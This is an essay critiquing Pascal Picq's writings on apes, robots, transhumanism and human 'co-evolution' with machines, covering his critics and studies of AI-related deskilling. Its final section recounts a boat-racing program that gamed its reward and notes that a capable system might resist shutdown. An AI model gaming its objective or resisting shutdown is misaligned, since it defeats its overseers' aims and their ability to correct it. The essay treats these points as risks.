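Picq's first book about robots, *Qui va prendre le pouvoir ?* (2017), is mostly about apes and politicians. It opens with portraits of a dozen monkeys and apes. Picq then describes scheming among chimpanzees and compares them with French presidents from Giscard d'Estaing to Hollande. Robots and artificial intelligence appear only in the third part. Pièces et main d'œuvre, an anti-technology group in Grenoble, attacked the book in September 2017 in *M. Picq fait de la prospective*. The group quoted the book at length and thought the third part had nothing to do with the rest.

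Picq did see a connection, and his interest in digital platforms was part of it. In a passage the group quoted, he explains that he was due to give the opening talk at the first conference of the observatory of uberisation, in the National Assembly on 25 January 2017. Trouble with the building's security services stopped the meeting, and Picq admitted that he should have checked his registration. His lecture agency says he was a member of the observatory, and the planned talk shows that he at least played a part in it.

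*Le nouvel âge de l'humanité* is a conversation about transhumanism with a student at a French high school. It has sold over 6,000 copies, according to 2 Seas Agency's *The New Age For Humanity*. *L'intelligence artificielle et les chimpanzés du futur* followed in early 2019. Picq gave a short version of his ideas to the French software company Dassault Systèmes in *Are machines, like animals, governed by the laws of evolution?* (2019).

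### Apes first, then machines

Picq starts from the claim that people who don't understand apes won't understand machines either. In the 2017 book he asks how we could cope with artificial intelligences if we can't grasp the intelligence of chimpanzees and bonobos. He thinks people fail to prepare for intelligent machines "for the same idiotic reasons" that they deny apes have social and political intelligence.

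Picq made a better case when he told Dassault that, some fifty years ago, behaviourists studied animal intelligence by recording what they showed the animal and what it did, and treated the brain as a black box. Cognitive scientists later began to look inside. Picq sees similar ideas returning with AI, and he noted that the mathematician Cédric Villani's report for the French government recommended opening the black box.

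People who study animal minds can teach us something about artificial intelligence, mainly how easy it is to be fooled. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was reacting to small movements by the people asking the questions. Researchers have since found a similar problem in an image-recognition program, which identified photographs of horses partly by a copyright notice in the corner.

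But this is a lesson about how to run tests, and Picq wants people to know about apes themselves. Someone can be very good at building or testing chatbots without ever having observed apes. By Picq's own rule of ordering comparisons by kinship, studying chimpanzees can teach us far more about people than about chatbots, whose only link to our ancestors is the human writing that engineers used to train them.

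Picq also told Dassault that the Japanese are ahead in ethology and accept humanoid robots more readily, and he attributed both to a different way of thinking from the French. He gave no evidence for this. A country might also accept robots for practical reasons, such as a shortage of young workers.

### The planet of the apes syndrome

In Pierre Boulle's 1963 novel *La Planète des singes*, people on another planet have trained apes as servants. They leave more and more to the apes, stop bothering to think, and end up living like animals while the apes run everything. Picq calls this kind of decline the planet of the apes syndrome, and thinks robots and AI could bring it about.

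Picq argues that people will passively give power to robots if AI makes life so easy that they stop using their bodies and minds. "Robots are not going to take power", he wrote, in a passage quoted by the Revue Politique et Parlementaire in its review of the 2017 book. He compares this to what La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer, called voluntary servitude. La Boétie argued that a tyrant has power only because his subjects keep obeying, and that they would be free as soon as they stopped. Picq's version is gloomier, because someone who has forgotten how to do a job can't regain the skill just by switching off the machine.

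Picq isn't against robots. He complains that France has always preferred exploiting people to trusting robots, and points out that Germany has more robots and also more industrial jobs. He would rather see companies install machines than move abroad. He calls a world where robots do the work and people have *otium*, the Roman word for leisure, including leisure spent on study, "a reasonable utopia". Since he also warns about laziness, he presumably means that people can safely give up drudgery if they find something demanding to do instead. But he worried that such a society could split into a pampered elite and everyone else, as in the film *Elysium*.

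In *Urban Co-evolutions*, a 2021 interview about cities, Picq complained about "smombies", or smartphone zombies, who walk with headphones on and their eyes on a screen. He said that our ancestors gradually came to stand up straight, and now "we are moving backward".

That may be a fair complaint about pavements, but it isn't evolution, because parents don't pass on a stoop they got from looking at a phone. Lamarck thought that body parts weaken through disuse and that children inherit the loss, but Picq is normally a Darwinian. Species do lose abilities they no longer need, as some cave fish have lost their eyes, but this takes many generations. If machines make people less able within a few years, the cause must be lack of practice, and more practice might reverse it.

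### Do people who use AI lose their skills?

Researchers have begun to measure this. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

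The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it is striking that the rate fell so soon. But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, and the patients or the workload may have changed at the same time.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published stronger evidence the same year, from an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised maths without AI, some with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and some with a version that gave hints based on teachers' advice and held back the answers. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version did 127% better. Then everyone took an exam without AI. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hint-giving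 version did about as well.

This supports Picq up to a point. Students who could get the chatbot to do their thinking learned less, and those who had to keep thinking mostly avoided the harm. But the researchers chose which version the students got, and they wrote the instructions that made one version hold back its answers. Picq says the danger lies in how people use machines, and he tends to blame laziness. In this experiment, a lot depended on how the researchers had set up the chatbot.

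Both studies also cover a single skill over a few months. A worse maths exam result is far from enough evidence for what Picq told Dassault, that if machines replace our physical and cognitive abilities, they will enslave us and "humankind's days will be numbered".

### Three kinds of co-evolution

Picq proposes co-evolution with machines as the alternative to decline. He distinguishes this from co-adaptation, in which two species depend on each other and change together, such as an orchid with a deep flower and a butterfly with a tongue long enough to feed from it. In co-evolution, as he defines it, one species does something for another, which does something for a third, and a change in any of them affects the whole ecosystem. Most biologists would also call the orchid and butterfly co-evolution, so his terms may confuse readers who know the subject.

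Picq describes three co-evolutions. The first, between living things, has never stopped. For example, people are still evolving along with the microbes in their bodies, and researchers now use AI to study them.

The second is between people and their own techniques and customs. For example, genes for digesting milk in adulthood spread among some peoples after they began to keep herds, though he doesn't give this example in the interview.

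Picq thinks the third is about to begin, as technology transforms our knowledge of other species and our relations with ecosystems. His example is One Health, an approach in which doctors and vets work together on diseases that could cause pandemics. The programme is sensible, but it's hard to see what is evolving in it, or how it differs from the second kind.

For people and machines to co-evolve, the machines have to evolve too. Picq says that part of AI is already moving towards "artificial Darwinism". Some programs work by producing random variants and keeping the best, but most of today's AI doesn't. Engineers train a neural network by calculating which small changes to its internal numbers would reduce its errors, then making those changes. In 2021 Picq also called machine learning "completely bio-inspired", which is an exaggeration, because artificial neural networks are only loosely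 based on the brain.

### Transhumanism and the chimpanzees of the future

Picq also uses co-evolution to answer the transhumanists. He says they believe that human health, lifespan and intelligence peaked in the late twentieth century, and that we now need technology to enhance ourselves further. He told Dassault that he doesn't think this will happen, and that the third co-evolution will instead change how we live with other species.

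He hasn't always distinguished the two so clearly. On Odile Jacob's page for the 2017 book, he wrote that our bodies and minds have reached the limits of their "natural" evolution and that new technologies let us improve them. That is very close to the belief he rejects in the interview. According to 2 Seas Agency's summary of the book for the lycée student, transhumanism is itself leading us into a third co-evolution.

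Perhaps he objects less to enhancing people than to doing it by adding machines to their bodies. He also wrote in 2017 that our only chance is "augmented intelligence", by which he seems to mean people thinking with the help of machines.

The phrase "the chimpanzees of the future" in Picq's 2019 title comes from the British roboticist Kevin Warwick, who had a chip implanted in his arm in 1998 and electrodes in a nerve in 2002. According to Pièces et main d'œuvre, the newspaper *Libération* quoted him in May 2002 as saying that people who chose to remain human and refused implants would have a serious handicap and would be a subspecies, "the chimpanzees of the future".

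Picq attributed the phrase to an unnamed pioneer of robotics and said it was about people who refuse to accept AI. Refusing AI is much less drastic than turning down surgery. He added that the pioneer probably doesn't understand how intelligent chimpanzees are.

Pièces et main d'œuvre complained that Picq never mentioned Warwick's threat in the 2017 book. That same month they published a *Manifesto of the Chimpanzees of the Future* against transhumanism, using Warwick's insult as a name for themselves. Picq's title came more than a year later, but Warwick's phrase had been in print since 2002, and there is no evidence that Picq took it from the group.

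### Is it evolution, or somebody's decision?

The group's attack on Picq is abusive (they begin by calling him an old male showing off on his academic territory), but they make a serious point. Picq writes that "a new phase of human evolution has just begun". They reply that there is nothing natural about it. Scientists, engineers, managers and entrepreneurs develop the machines for their own purposes, and calling the result evolution makes their choices look inevitable. Telling people to "adapt" then amounts to telling them to submit. The group ask why taxpayers should fund research that makes them redundant, and why people should think they are fighting machines when they are fighting the machines' owners.

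When Picq warns about passivity, he assumes that people could act differently. He writes that humans are "more than ever" the actors in these upheavals, though not always conscious ones. According to the publisher's text for *Sapiens face à sapiens*, his history of our species, humans are now solely responsible for their own future.

But these statements are about humanity as a whole, so they answer only half of the complaint. A company director who buys warehouse robots has far more choice than the people who used to pack the boxes. Picq also writes of a connected society "that imposes itself on us". He asks whether to fear the changes or welcome them, and answers neither, because "we must adapt".

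Biology doesn't support that "must". Darwin explained how populations come to fit their surroundings, but that doesn't mean people ought to accept any particular invention. The group gave some credit to the philosopher Peter Singer, whom Picq cites, for separating facts from values in this way.

Picq sounded closer to his critics in 2021. He warned against "solutionism", the belief that technology can solve every problem, and he wanted residents to help plan their own cities. He called this a policy of co-evolution, so here adapting includes having a say. This would probably not have satisfied Pièces et main d'œuvre, who don't believe that a general assembly can run the internet or a railway, and who would rather destroy the machinery than share it.

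### Chatbots and dangerous machines

In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Picq listed chatbots among the machines already around us. His most recent statement on AI seems to be *L'IA et le nouvel âge des intelligences*, a lecture on Nantes University's video site. The recording is undated, but the accompanying note describes him as a former researcher at the Collège de France, so he probably gave the lecture after his 2023 memoir.

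In the abstract, Picq says we should stop looking for intelligence in space and recognise the many kinds on our own planet. He calls for an "anthropology of intelligences" that would treat human, animal and artificial intelligence as different kinds rather than ranks on one scale. The idea was already in the subtitle of his 2019 book. He says the human brain is above all a social brain, made for exchanges with other intelligences, and asks what happens to the brain and to relationships when people submit to networks and to algorithms designed to hold their attention.

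His emphasis has shifted a little since 2017, when he worried more about idleness, but his basic argument is the same. He doesn't mention chatbots in the abstract, though they would be an obvious test of his idea about the social brain, because people now hold long conversations with them.

He also gives little attention to the possibility that a machine could do harm by pursuing an aim its makers never intended. He told Dassault that the threat "will not come from the machines" but from how we interact with them. Yet in 2016, researchers at OpenAI had already described a simple case. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to score higher on average than human players by going in circles and hitting the same few targets, even though it kept crashing and catching fire and never finished the race.

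The researchers had rewarded the wrong thing, though nobody had been lazy. A much more capable system with a badly chosen aim could do serious damage, and might resist being switched off because that would stop it from achieving it. Pièces et main d'œuvre touched on this problem in 2017, when they said they couldn't see why such intelligent and autonomous machines would care about preserving the human species.

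This is a surprising gap for a specialist in evolution. Picq wrote in 2017 that we are entering a "Darwinian digital space" that increasingly escapes our control. If he is right, programs that are good at spreading will spread whether or not they are good for us. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in much the same way, without anyone intending it.
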